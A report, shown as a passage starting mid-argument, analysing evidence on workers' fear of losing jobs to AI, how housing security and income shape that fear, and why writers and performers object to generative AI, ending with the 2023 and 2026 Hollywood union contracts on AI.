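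How long people used AI and what they used it for also matter. If AI use fully explained the American figure of 3.2 points per ten weekly hours, half an hour would raise perceived risk by about 0.16 points. A survey of 1,041 people could not detect so small a change, especially since it asked whether job loss was likely instead of asking for a percentage. Someone whose estimate rose from 10% to 20% would probably have called job loss unlikely both times. The researchers also chose the British participants' tasks, and a bookkeeper who sees ChatGPT tidy up an email learns little about whether it could do the accounts.

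The experiment's date may matter even more. The University of St.Gallen, where Haslberger works, notes that ChatGPT was still new in mid-2023 and that fear for one's own job may rise as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more widely. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that AI's success rate on a set of software engineering problems rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. Repeating the experiment with a current model could produce a different result.

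The experiment is therefore good evidence that a short encounter with the AI of 2023 improved people's opinion of it, but only weak evidence about the effects of using AI at work for months. The American survey covers people with months of use but can't show that use caused their fear. Results from other surveys conflict even on whether users are more afraid. The Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, argues that familiarity with AI makes the threat feel more personal, but in a Public Record poll, daily users were less worried about their jobs. A researcher could find out whether use causes fear by giving AI tools to a random half of a workforce and asking everyone a year later how worried they are about their jobs.

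### Layoffs and what employers say about them

Workers who do not use AI on the job may get their fear from alarming predictions in the news. Fairlie and Wu (2026) collect several executives' views in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, worried that new graduates could face their highest unemployment in years. But Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense".

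Employers also blame AI when they announce job cuts. US employers attributed 28% of the cuts they announced in November 2026 to AI, according to a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Many of these employers were insurers and makers of consumer products, whose workers might until then have seen AI layoffs as a problem for technology companies. That month, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it planned to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30% by 2030.

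*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网, reports that employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI from January to November, 160% more than in the same months of 2025. Blumenfeld (2026) writes in *Challenger Report* that total announced cuts fell by 41% over the same period. So someone who followed news about layoffs in 2026 would have heard AI blamed far more often than the year before, even though employers were announcing far fewer cuts.

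Few people can have seen such a layoff firsthand. Roughly 160 million people work in the United States, so the 142,393 cuts come to less than one job in a thousand. Employers' explanations aren't always reliable, though even a false one can frighten the people who hear it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI, argues that companies have used AI as a scapegoat for cuts they wanted to make anyway.

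It is unclear how much of workers' fear comes from the news. Neither the American survey nor Anthropic's analysis measured what people had heard, and people who already feel threatened may pay more attention to stories about layoffs. The strongest reason to suspect that the news contributes is that fear is so common among people with no experience of AI at work.

### Have the feared losses begun?

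Hartley and colleagues also tested whether workers had reason to be afraid. They compared occupations more exposed to AI with less exposed ones before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If AI were putting people out of work, job postings should have fallen in the more exposed occupations relative to the others, and more workers should have become unemployed.

Neither the fall in job postings nor the rise in workers becoming unemployed was statistically significant. In occupations where predicted AI use was ten percentage points higher, postings fell by 2.7% relative to other occupations, with a margin of error running from a fall of about 8% to a small rise. The share of workers who became unemployed in a given month rose by 0.14 percentage points, and the researchers could rule out a rise of more than about 0.37 points.

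In one check, which used Anthropic's exposure measure, job postings did fall, by a statistically significant 11% for every ten points of predicted AI use. The researchers give this result little weight because Anthropic's measure is based on where people already use AI, and firms that are short of money may both adopt AI and stop hiring. Their objection is reasonable, but the finding that postings did not fall still depends on the choice of exposure measure.

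The layoff test is less precise than it appears. About 1.1% of workers become unemployed in a given month, so an extra 0.37 points would raise that rate by a third, or by more than four points over a year. Workers expected a smaller difference, since the more exposed gave 21% and the less exposed 16%, which are about three points apart when converted to yearly rates. The test could have missed a real difference of three points a year between two groups whose AI use differs by ten points.

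Figures for the whole economy are stronger evidence that the losses have not arrived. If AI were eliminating 10.6% of jobs a year, the monthly flow into unemployment would nearly double. But unemployment was 4% in November 2026, slightly lower than in October. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that employers shed 6,000 jobs that month, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000. One bad month could have many causes, and in Challenger's count employers attributed more of November's cuts to market and economic conditions than to AI. Announced cuts fell 41% over the year, but this isn't evidence that AI is harmless, because more than half of the fall came from government, where announced cuts had been exceptionally large in 2025.

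The clearest signs of harm are among young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues analyzed payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month. They found that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with a 15% shortfall in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers, and total employment in the sample grew.

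Firms reduced the number of young people in these jobs mainly by hiring fewer rather than dismissing more. Employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and held steady or rose where they mostly use it to support their own work.

AI may not be the cause of the gap. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates when the study first appeared in 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked and remains when they exclude technology firms. They acknowledge that it shrinks when they account for the level of education in each occupation, that some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and that the gap is smaller in national surveys. They describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured an effect of AI.

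Several other studies have found reduced hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people in France have fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. But fewer contracts have ended as well, and firms that use AI intensively have about as many employees as the record of other firms would suggest.

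Fairlie and Wu found no evidence that AI had raised unemployment among young graduates. They studied Americans aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work. Unemployment in this group was not unusually high compared with previous summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they also counted people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking.

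These results are compatible with the payroll data. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a shop manager is missing from an exposed occupation without being unemployed. Such losses would also be hard to see in Hartley's layoff data, because these graduates were never hired into the jobs they wanted. The evidence so far gives most people who already have a job little reason to think that AI is about to take it, but the fear has a firmer basis for people trying to enter exposed occupations.

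### Forecasts and present data

Hartley and colleagues write that workers' fears "are not borne out", but their data can't settle that. A worker who gave a 20% chance in March 2026 was estimating the risk through March 2028. The study's job postings end in February 2025 and its unemployment data in November 2025, before that period began. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether workers are correctly predicting future losses.

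If AI replaces people gradually, small job losses should appear before large ones, and each quarter without early losses makes a 20% loss by 2028 less likely. Current data are less informative if firms wait until AI can do a whole job and then cut many positions at once. A firm may also need years to reorganise around a tool that its staff already know can do their work.

One worker's experience cannot prove their forecast wrong. Someone who saw a 20% chance of losing their job to AI within two years, and still has it at the end of them, had thought they would probably keep it. A fair test would take a large group of people who gave about 20%, count how many lost their jobs in that time, and establish whether AI was the reason. The first answers in the survey come from AI users in early 2025, so the two years they were asked about end in early 2027.

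## Expected income, social status and housing security

Hartley and colleagues found that American workers see, on average, a 20% chance of losing their job to AI within two years. Two accountants at the same firm who both give that estimate may still feel very differently about the technology if one has savings and a paid-off house, while the other has neither and expects any future job to pay less.

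A simple formula gives a first estimate of what a worker stands to lose:

expected loss = probability of job loss × monthly income lost × months out of work

The monthly income lost is take-home pay minus whatever replaces it, such as unemployment benefits.

### A renter and a homeowner

In this invented example, Maya rents a flat and Tom owns his house outright. They have the same job, and each takes home $4,000 a month and sees a 20% chance of losing the job to AI. Each would then get $1,500 a month in benefits, $2,500 less than they take home now, and expects to need six months to find other work. The expected loss for each is 0.20 × $2,500 × 6 = $3,000.

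Both have $5,600 in savings, so on this figure both look safe. But $3,000 is an average, and neither of them can actually lose that amount. They will either keep their jobs and lose nothing, or lose them and be $15,000 worse off. An insurer with thousands of customers can plan around the average. A household needs to know how long it could pay its bills:

months covered = savings ÷ (fixed monthly costs − monthly income while out of work)

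| | Maya, who rents | Tom, who owns outright |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Rent, or property tax, insurance and repairs | $1,500 a month | $400 a month |
| Food, transport and other bills | $1,400 a month | $1,400 a month |
| Unemployment benefits | $1,500 a month | $1,500 a month |
| Shortfall | $1,400 a month | $300 a month |
| Savings | $5,600 | $5,600 |
| Months covered | 4 | Almost 19 |
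| Position after six months | $2,800 short | $3,800 left |

Maya runs out of money after four months, and by the end of the sixth she is short by nearly two months' rent. Tom still has most of his savings then. He could last 19 months if his benefits continued, but most US states stop paying after about six months, so he could last about eight, still twice as long as Maya.

If Maya came to believe her risk was 10% instead of 20%, her expected loss would halve to $1,500, but a layoff would still leave her $2,800 short. She could reasonably stay worried, and a pollster who asked only about probabilities would not learn why.

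Real renters and outright owners seldom have the same pay and savings. Outright owners tend to be older and wealthier, and some are close to drawing a pension. The example holds everything else equal to isolate the effect of housing costs, which is hard to do with survey data.

### How close renters are to missing a payment

If Maya earns $5,000 a month before tax, her rent takes 30% of it. Many American renters pay a larger share. *Recent Trends in Renter Financial Security and Homebuying Intentions*, published in June 2026 by the Philadelphia Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, estimates that 53.5% of renters spent more than 30% of their gross income on rent and 27.7% spent more than half. The estimates come from a January 2026 survey of about 1,500 renters. They use each renter's own income, which can exaggerate the strain on people who live with another earner, but census data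 on whole households give a similar figure of 49% for 2024.

About one renter in five had missed a rent payment, paid late or paid only part of it in the previous three months, down from about one in four in early 2025. Over the same period, however, more renters fell behind on other debts or monthly bills. In January 2026, 26.0% of renters said they had skipped or underpaid these in the past year, compared with 16.9% of owners with a mortgage and 9.3% of owners without one.

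Earlier work with the same survey found that renters were more likely than owners to miss housing payments, especially after losing a job or a month's income. To cope with financial shocks, renters more often cut back on essentials such as food or medical care, or borrowed from friends and family, while owners more often withdrew money from their retirement savings.

A layoff would probably do more immediate harm to a typical renter than to a typical owner, though much of the difference may come from renters' lower wealth rather than from renting itself. The figures don't show whether renters are more afraid of AI. People who already struggle with bills may have more pressing worries, and many of them do work that AI can't do.

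In the same survey, the share of renters who planned to take out a mortgage within six months fell by 8.8 points in a year, to 6.4%. Among renters earning $120,000 or more, it fell by 34 points. The researchers attribute the fall to weaker consumer confidence and a reduced sense of financial security, which can have many causes. Fear about AI could be one of them, because high earners are more likely to have jobs that are exposed to AI, and people who doubt that their salary will last have good reason to avoid a 30-year loan.

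### A home as private insurance

The political scientist Ben Ansell argues in *The Political Economy of Ownership* (2014) that a home is a kind of self-insurance. Owners who lose their jobs can borrow against the house or sell it, so they don't have to cut their spending as much. When house prices rise, this insurance is worth more, and owners have less need of unemployment benefits and pensions. Ansell therefore expected owners to support social spending less when their homes gained value and more when prices fell.

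He tested this with surveys in the United States and Britain that interviewed the same people repeatedly. This is better than comparing owners with renters at one moment, because the two groups differ in many other ways. Changes in house prices strongly affected people's views of social policy, particularly among right-wing voters. In a 2009 survey of 29 countries, people with more housing wealth also supported redistribution less.

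Conley and Gifford, in *Home Ownership, Social Insurance and the Welfare State*, found a similar pattern across countries, with lower social spending where home ownership was higher. They suggest that people buy homes partly to make up for weak state protection. If so, low spending increases home ownership, but it could also be true that valuable homes reduce demand for spending, as Ansell argues.

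If Ansell is right, Tom will probably care less than Maya about unemployment benefits, but it is harder to say whether he will also be less hostile to AI.

A house is poor protection against a sudden layoff. Ansell points out that selling takes time and that people plan for retirement but not for unemployment, so he expects home ownership to reduce support for pensions more than support for unemployment benefits. A worker who gets two weeks' notice can't sell a house in that time, but someone who expects their occupation to shrink over ten years can sell and move somewhere cheaper, as people do when they retire.

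Many owners also have a mortgage, and Ansell expects the insurance effect to be weaker among them because they own less of the house and are more at risk of losing it. A couple who bought last year with a small deposit may be worse off than Maya, since their monthly payment is at least as hard to meet and they could also lose the deposit.

The house may also lose value for the same reason its owner loses a job. Ansell cites 2001 work by Scheve and Slaughter, who argued that homeowners in regions with uncompetitive industries oppose free-trade deals that could lower local house prices. Similarly, if AI led insurers to cut staff in a city full of insurance offices, a claims handler who owns a home there could lose her salary and much of her wealth at once, while a renter could leave when the lease ends. On this argument, some homeowners have more reason than renters to want AI slowed down.

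Ansell also studied only support for compensating policy, so his results are no direct evidence about who wants AI restricted.

### A survey question about jobs and homes

Redfin's *3 in 5 Americans Fear AI Could Replace Jobs* reports a poll of 4,000 US residents that Ipsos conducted for the property brokerage in November 2025. Of those polled, 59% agreed that advances in AI would eliminate jobs and make it harder for people to afford homes. Agreement was similar among Democrats (63%) and Republicans (57%).

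The statement combines two claims, and respondents could only answer both together. Someone who expects mass layoffs but thinks they would make houses cheaper cannot answer accurately. Someone who feels strongly about jobs may agree with both claims without thinking much about housing. The 59% could therefore understate fear of job losses across society and overstate worry about housing. The statement is also about what will happen to "people", so a homeowner with no mortgage and no personal worries could agree with it.

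Thirty percent agreed with a more hopeful statement, that AI would boost the economy and help more people afford homes. This statement also combines two claims. Redfin listed the statements separately, so some people may have agreed with both.

To find out whether housing insecurity makes people more afraid of AI, researchers would need to compare renters and owners of the same age, income and perceived probability of job loss. Redfin breaks down its AI results by party but not by whether people rent or own. Bracha and colleagues adjusted their study of fear of job loss for income, location, industry, age, education and gender, but did not list housing among their controls. A link between housing insecurity and attitudes toward AI is plausible, but these surveys don't measure it, and the example of the insurance city suggests it may not always run in the expected direction.

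### The next job

The formula for expected loss leaves out any drop in pay after the worker finds another job, which may be the larger loss. If Maya's next job paid 16% less, the gap that Lachowska and colleagues found five years after layoffs in the Great Recession, she would lose $640 a month, or $38,400 over five years. That is more than twice what she would lose during six months out of work.

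People could thus care more about how they expect AI to affect pay and social status in general than about being laid off. People who keep their jobs could also care about these effects, since they may still expect to lose pay or status.

*The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), a national US survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 68% of respondents expected most jobs to pay too little for a decent lifestyle, and 62% expected most available jobs to be dull and unfulfilling. These are expectations about most jobs, so probably fewer people fear this for themselves.

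The survey also suggests what people would lose besides money. Among workers, 81% called paid work extremely or very important to their family role, 70% to their meaning and purpose, and 64% to their identity. Unemployment benefits don't replace any of these. Among all adults, 65% agreed that people would lose their sense of purpose and dignity if AI made work less meaningful, although someone can agree with that and still doubt that AI will have this effect.

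Half of workers were extremely or very confident that they could adapt their skills for their current job, but only 40% were as confident that they would control their career path. Among people who used chatbots or similar tools on the job, 46% said that doing the job better was an important reason for using them, while 22% said the same of a possible raise or promotion. Many people seem to find AI useful without expecting it to lead to a raise or promotion.

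### Who people expect to gain

In the June 2026 Ipsos survey for Groundwork Collaborative, a liberal advocacy group, American workers and jobseekers were pessimistic about who would benefit from widespread use of AI at work.

| Who will benefit | Share |
|---|---|
| Only business owners and executives | 16% |
| Mostly business owners and executives | 35% |
| Owners, executives and workers equally | 27% |
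| Mostly workers | 5% |
| Only workers | 1% |
| Nobody | 14% |

Groundwork Collaborative emphasises that 51% named owners and executives and only 6% named workers. But the 35% who chose "mostly" owners and executives gave an answer that implies some benefit for workers. Together with those who chose an equal split or named workers, they bring the share who expected workers to benefit at least a little to 68%, while 30% expected workers to get nothing. Most people seem to object to an unfair division of the gains, rather than believe that AI will make every worker poorer.

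People also distinguish between growth and jobs. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports on an October poll of more than 7,300 adults by Axios, a news site, and the polling company CivicScience. Positive answers outnumbered negative ones by 10 points on whether AI would speed up economic growth, but negative answers led by 30.4 points on whether it would create more jobs. Berkowitz describes this as a gap between what people think AI will do collectively and what they think it will do to individuals. But both statements are about the economy as a whole, so the answers fit better with a belief that the economy will grow and that most of the money will go to people who don't depend on wages.

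This pessimism may be fairly recent. *Worker Anxiety Over AI Is Growing* (2026) compares two surveys by Jobs for the Future, an American non-profit that works on education and employment. The organisation asked people whether AI was doing more good or more harm when it came to finding jobs, building wealth and securing their quality of life. In late 2024, more people saw good than harm. In late 2025, 44% of 3,020 respondents said more harm and 38% said more good. Among women, 49% said more harm and 33% said more good. Like Redfin's question, this one combines several things, so a person who has made money on technology shares but can't find a job has to weigh both in a single answer.

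### People who build AI

People who work on AI are far more likely than the public to think they will gain from it. In 2025, Pew compared more than 5,000 US adults with about 1,000 AI experts. Among the experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally and 15% expected it to harm them. Among the public, 24% expected benefit, 43% expected harm and 33% were not sure. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, compared the unsure group to undecided voters in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Among the rest of the public, 36% expected to benefit, still less than half the share among experts.

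The experts were also more positive about the effect of AI on how people do their jobs (73%, compared with 23% of the public) and on the economy (69% and 21%). They may know more about the technology, but they also earn their living from it. Yam and her interviewer noted that people who thought AI would do harm might never have entered the field, or might have left it.

Anthropic has since compared its own staff with the public. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that more than half of the staff thought AI could handle at least 80% of their current work by 2030, while only 5% of US workers expected that of their own work. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, the researchers surveyed 10,980 US adults and 1,334 staff in August 2026. On average, staff thought AI could cover 75% of their working hours by 2030,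 compared with 28% among employed members of the public.

Expecting AI to be able to do their work does not seem to be enough to make people fear it, since the staff of AI companies expect this but are not among the most frightened. The staff also do not seem more optimistic about how automation affects employment. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was about equally strong among staff and the public.

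Employees of an AI company may lose less than other workers if AI takes over their tasks, because they often own shares in the company and the same technology could make them richer. In the formula, their monthly income lost might be small, or even negative. Pew's results fit this explanation, since most of its experts expected to benefit personally. But Pew's experts and Anthropic's staff are different people, and a proper test would ask the same people how much of their work AI will do and whether they expect to be better off.

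Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers into an economic model and calculated the growth they implied for 2030. The median was 17.1% a year for staff and 5.4% for the public, which is still about twice the usual US growth rate. So people can expect rapid growth and still doubt that they will share in it.

### Pay, education and worry

Some of the evidence suggests that the people with the least money are the most afraid of AI. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) gives the Ipsos results by income. Among workers earning under $50,000, 10% said AI would replace their job, and more than one in five expected it to make their job harder or less fulfilling. Only 5% of high earners said AI would replace their job. The news site Semafor reported from the same survey that 40% of workers earning $100,000 or more expected AI to improve their job, compared with 19% of those earning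 under $50,000.

Black workers were three times as likely as white workers to expect AI to replace them (12% versus 4%). Groundwork Collaborative did not adjust for pay or occupation, so it is unclear how much of that gap reflects the kinds of jobs people have. Unemployed people were also more likely than people with jobs to say AI was having a bad effect on their line of work (41% versus 27%). Some of them may have lost work to AI, but months of unanswered applications could also lead someone to blame AI for a search that was failing for other reasons.

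Other surveys find more worry among people with more education. Bracha and colleagues found that in late 2025, Americans with doctorates or professional degrees were the most likely to worry about at least one bad outcome, such as losing their job or earning less. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking* (2026) reports that worry about job loss also rose with education in a poll of nearly 52,000 Americans for Anthropic. The same was true in King's College London's British survey. The household poll that Reuters reported did not show this pattern.

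These results conflict less than they seem to, because Groundwork Collaborative counted people who said AI will replace their job, while Bracha and colleagues counted people who were worried. Most of the difference by income disappears when surveys ask about the country. In Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026), about two-thirds of workers at every level of pay and education expected AI to make working life worse.

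Well-paid workers also have reasons to worry. Anthropic found that their jobs tend to be more exposed to AI, so the probability in the formula may be higher for them. They would also lose more income, because unemployment benefits are capped. A lawyer who takes home $10,000 a month and would get $2,000 in benefits would lose $8,000 a month, more than three times as much as Maya. She may have a big mortgage and school fees to pay, and after fifteen years in one profession she may find nothing else that pays nearly as well. But she probably has more savings, and she may own shares that rise if AI succeeds. Neither the formula nor the surveys show whether rich or poor workers should, in general, be more afraid.

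Whether AI already helps people at work may affect their fear of losing their job more than their income does. Bracha and colleagues asked workers who had some contact with AI whether it had made them more productive. After adjusting for income, education and other differences, they estimated that 6.1% of those who strongly agreed were worried about losing their job, compared with 21.2% of those who neither agreed nor disagreed. The share was also low, at 6.4%, among workers who strongly disagreed, probably because AI did little of their work.

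The workers who strongly agreed were also more likely to plan to ask for a raise because of AI (14%, compared with 3.1% of the neutral group). They appear to think AI improves their bargaining position, while the neutral group had handed some tasks to AI and got little in return. The neutral group was also the most likely to say AI had brought new and unmanageable expectations at work.

Only 6% of the workers in this analysis strongly agreed, or fewer than 80 people in a survey of about 1,300 households. Feeling secure may also come before using AI, since workers who trust their employer could be more willing to try it and to speak well of it afterwards.

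## Why writers, artists and performers object to generative AI

In the Boston Fed survey, workers who said AI had made them much more productive were among the least worried about losing their jobs. Creative workers often say AI saves them time but fear it anyway. They also raise objections that have little to do with employment, including that AI companies trained models on their work without asking, that software can copy a voice or a face, and that books and films will get worse. A poll that finds artists hostile to AI could reflect any of these complaints, so it is weak evidence that fear of losing work turns people against AI.

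### Four complaints

Replacing an artist's lost income may not resolve her other objections to generative AI. Suppose an illustrator earned £20,000 a year from book covers until an AI company trained an image model on her drawings without asking her. Publishers now use the model to make cheap covers, strangers type in her name to make and sell pictures in her style, and she thinks the covers in bookshops have become dull and alike. If the government replaced the whole £20,000, she would still have reason to object to the use of her drawings without permission, the imitations and the look of the covers.

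| Complaint | What would address it | What full income support would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Lost income | Benefits, retraining, minimum pay or staffing terms | Little, while the support lasts |
| Training without consent or payment | A duty to ask first, paid licences, disclosure of training data | Companies could still use the work without asking |
| Loss of credit and control over style, voice or likeness | Credit rules, consent for each use of a replica, laws against impersonation | Others could still pass off a copy as the artist's own work or performance |
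| Damage to the meaning or quality of the work | Labels, AI-free publishing, funding for human work | Audiences would still get work that the artist thinks is worse |

A right to refuse training would not protect the illustrator's income either. A model trained on millions of other pictures could still make covers without her drawings, and if she accepted a fee for them, she would be helping to build a model that competes with her. The right would also do little to prevent imitation, since copyright protects particular works and not an artist's style.

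Requiring developers to ask permission before training on creative work is a restrictive policy because it limits how they build AI, whereas income support is a compensating policy and retraining an adaptive one. An artist who supports this requirement because she thinks unpaid use is unfair could therefore look, in a survey, like someone who wants to slow AI down to save jobs.

### What British novelists object to

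Between February and May 2025, Clementine Collett surveyed 258 published novelists in the UK, 32 literary agents and 42 other people who work in fiction publishing. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports that 51% of the novelists thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely. Some 39% said generative AI had already reduced their income, and 85% expected it to lower their income in future.

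Much of the lost income seems to come from work other than novels. The median UK author earned £7,000 in 2022, and Collett says most authors also depend on work such as copywriting and translation, which is "rapidly drying up". AI could therefore make it impossible for them to keep writing novels even if no reader chose a machine-written one. Benefits designed for laid-off employees suit these authors badly, because a freelancer who loses work gradually has no employer and no date of dismissal.

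Novelists also reported harm to their reputations. Some had found books on Amazon under their names that they hadn't written. Others had received bad reviews that jumbled names and characters, which they took as a sign that AI had written them. Some also worried that readers would suspect them of using AI themselves.

Of the novelists, 59% said they knew that companies had trained AI on their work without permission or payment. The UK government had proposed an opt-out system, under which AI companies could use published work unless its owner objected. Of everyone surveyed, 83% thought this would be bad for publishing, and 93% of the novelists said they would probably or definitely opt out. Opting out was the only way to object to unpaid use, so novelists who would do so might still license their work for a fee. Of all respondents, 86% preferred a system in which developers ask first and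 pay. About half of the novelists (48%) wanted a union or authors' society to handle the licences.

Collett also asked how novelists felt about using AI for particular tasks.

| Use of AI | Novelists who felt "extremely negative" |
|---|---|
| Writing a whole novel | 97% |
| Writing short sections | 87% |
| Editing text | 43% |
| Looking up facts or information | 30% |

Concern about income alone can't easily explain these answers. A tool that wrote short passages could help a novelist finish more books, yet almost as many respondents rejected it as rejected machine-written novels. The historical novelist Stephen May worried that AI would take the "friction" and "pain" out of a first draft and leave a weaker book. Others expected fiction to become blander and more formulaic. Better models might change the minds of authors who object to bland writing, but not of those who value a novel because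 a person wrote it.

These novelists were not hostile to AI in general. A third used it in their writing process, mostly to look things up, and 80% of all respondents agreed that it benefits parts of society.

Even if Collett had drawn the 258 novelists at random, the 51% would have a margin of error of about six points. A more serious problem is that novelists chose whether to answer, and those who had lost work or were angry about AI training had more reason to. Unions and authors' societies face the same problem when they survey their own members. Some of the answers were also about other people. Two-thirds of respondents called romance authors "extremely threatened", but most respondents presumably don't write romance, and polls of the public suggest that people are gloomier about other people's work than about their own.

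### Using the tools and fearing them

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) published the results of 1,250 interviews about AI at work, conducted by its model Claude. The company recruited the participants through crowdworker platforms, where people do small paid tasks online, but all of them had another main occupation. A thousand came from the general workforce, 125 were scientists and 125 were creative professionals. Almost half of the creative group were writers and about a fifth were visual artists. The rest included filmmakers, designers, musicians and craft workers. Each interview took 10 to 15 minutes, and a human researcher then analysed the transcripts with Claude's help.

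Of the creative workers, 97% said AI saved them time, and 68% said it made their work better. A web content writer had gone from 2,000 words a day to more than 5,000. A photographer who used AI for routine editing delivered pictures in about three weeks instead of twelve.

The same group talked about losing work. A voice actor said that parts of the trade, such as industrial voice acting, had "essentially died". A composer feared that music platforms would use AI and their own catalogues to produce endless cheap music. A creative director who no longer hired a product photographer at $2,000 a day admitted that "my gain is another creative's loss". Anthropic says economic anxiety was present throughout these interviews but doesn't report how many people expressed it.

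One artist worried about having to sell AI-generated work to keep up with the market. Such pressure helps explain why people use a tool they fear. If AI raises a writer's output from 2,000 words a day to 5,000, two writers can do the work of five. If clients want no more text than before, three of the five lose their work, and those who refuse to use AI will probably be among them. So each writer has a reason to adopt it, even if all five would prefer that nobody did. The loss isn't certain, because cheaper text might lead clients to order more, as the Old Weaver of 1812 expected with cheaper thread.

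Creative workers who use AI also risk being judged for it. In the creative group, 70% mentioned trying to manage other people's judgement of their AI use, and one map artist did not want the stigma attached to their brand. But 69% of the general workforce also mentioned stigma, so it does not seem to be limited to the arts. It may hurt artists more, since some of their customers pay for work because a person made it.

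All 125 participants wanted to stay in control of what they made, but many admitted that they sometimes hadn't. One artist described their work as "60% AI, 40% my ideas", and a musician hated to admit that a plugin had most of the control. So people who chose to use AI can complain about losing control, as can people whose work somebody else copied.

Scientists, by comparison, generally did not fear losing their jobs to AI, and 91% wanted more help from it. Anthropic links this to the fact that AI could not yet do the core of their research, such as forming hypotheses and running experiments. In the general workforce, 55% expressed anxiety about AI's effect on their future. The contrast suggests that people fear AI more when it can do the part of the job they think of as their own, although scientists might answer differently if interviewed about today's models.

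The 125 creative workers aren't representative of their professions. Almost all of them used AI, whereas two-thirds of Collett's novelists did not use it for writing. The creative workers also knew that an AI company's model was interviewing them, which may have made some of them more polite about AI. Anthropic reports that designers were mostly frustrated, while visual artists were satisfied but worried. This comparison is based on only about 26 visual artists and even fewer designers. In the company's later survey of Claude users, the worried included artists and writers whom AI had slowed down, so people can fear AI without finding it useful.

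### What the 2023 strikes won

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for US film and television writers, went on strike on 2 May 2023 over both pay and AI. The guild had proposed barring studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts. According to VICE's *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over and Yes, Studios Can Use AI*, the AMPTP, which bargains for the studios, rejected the proposal and offered annual meetings about technology instead. Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA* dates the two sides' tentative agreement to 24 September.

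The final contract lets studios use AI but stops them from using it to reduce a writer's pay or credit. Without such a rule, a studio could generate a rough script, hire a writer to fix it and pay only a rewrite fee. The Writers Guild of America West explains that AI output does not count as literary material under the contract, so the studio must treat the person who works from it as the script's first writer. WGA East's *Summary of the 2023 WGA MBA* lists the other main terms. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require them to, and it must tell them if any material it gives them came from AI.

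These rules deal with income and credit together because a screen credit affects what a writer earns. They do not guarantee that a studio will commission as many scripts as before. The guild did not win a ban on using writers' work to train AI, but it reserved the right to argue that doing so breaks the contract or the law.

Actors cared more about controlling the use of their faces and voices. According to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards*, studios wanted to scan background performers, pay them for half a day and then use the scans for any purpose, including training AI. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, reached a deal in November 2023 that requires performers' consent.

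SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) explains the union's rules for digital replicas, which are copies of a performer's voice or likeness made with technology such as AI. A producer who wants to scan an actor must normally give 48 hours' notice and get consent in a form that the actor can't overlook, such as bold type or capital letters. To use the replica, the producer must describe the intended use and get consent, then ask again before using it in another project or in a different way. Further uses usually require further payment. The studio still owns the replica, so the actor's control comes from the contract.

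Two gaps remained. Producers could use a replica to dub a performance into another language without asking the actor, and SAG-AFTRA explained that its contracts already permitted dubbing. Producers could also go ahead during a strike with any use the actor had agreed to before it.

SAG-AFTRA (2023) announced that members approved the contract by 78% to 22%, on a turnout of 38%. Only about 30% of eligible members therefore voted for it, and the contract covered pay and much else besides AI. The union later extended similar protections to video games. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* explains that employers must report, within 90 days of a game's release, which characters used a replica and how they calculated the performer's pay. Without such a report, an actor might never find out that a payment was due.

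### What changed in 2026

Both unions agreed on new four-year contracts in spring 2026, before the old ones ran out. By then actors had begun to worry not only about replicas but also about AI-generated performers that resemble no real person, which Hollywood contracts call "synthetics". The best-known example, Tilly Norwood, had caused an outcry the year before. Consent rules don't protect actors against synthetics, because producers don't need anyone's consent to use them.

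People in the industry expected SAG-AFTRA to ask for a "Tilly Tax", which would require a production that used a synthetic performer to pay into a fund the amount it would have paid an actor. Two studio sources told TheWrap (*SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*) that the studios would not accept this, because they had not yet used synthetic performers and did not want rules for a hypothetical case.

The two sides agreed on a test instead. Producers state that they do not intend to use a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", and they must notify the union and bargain first. They have to show that value over both an actor in person and a digital replica of a real actor. For example, if a stunt is too dangerous for an actor, the union can ask why the producer can't use a replica, since an actor would have to consent to it and be paid.

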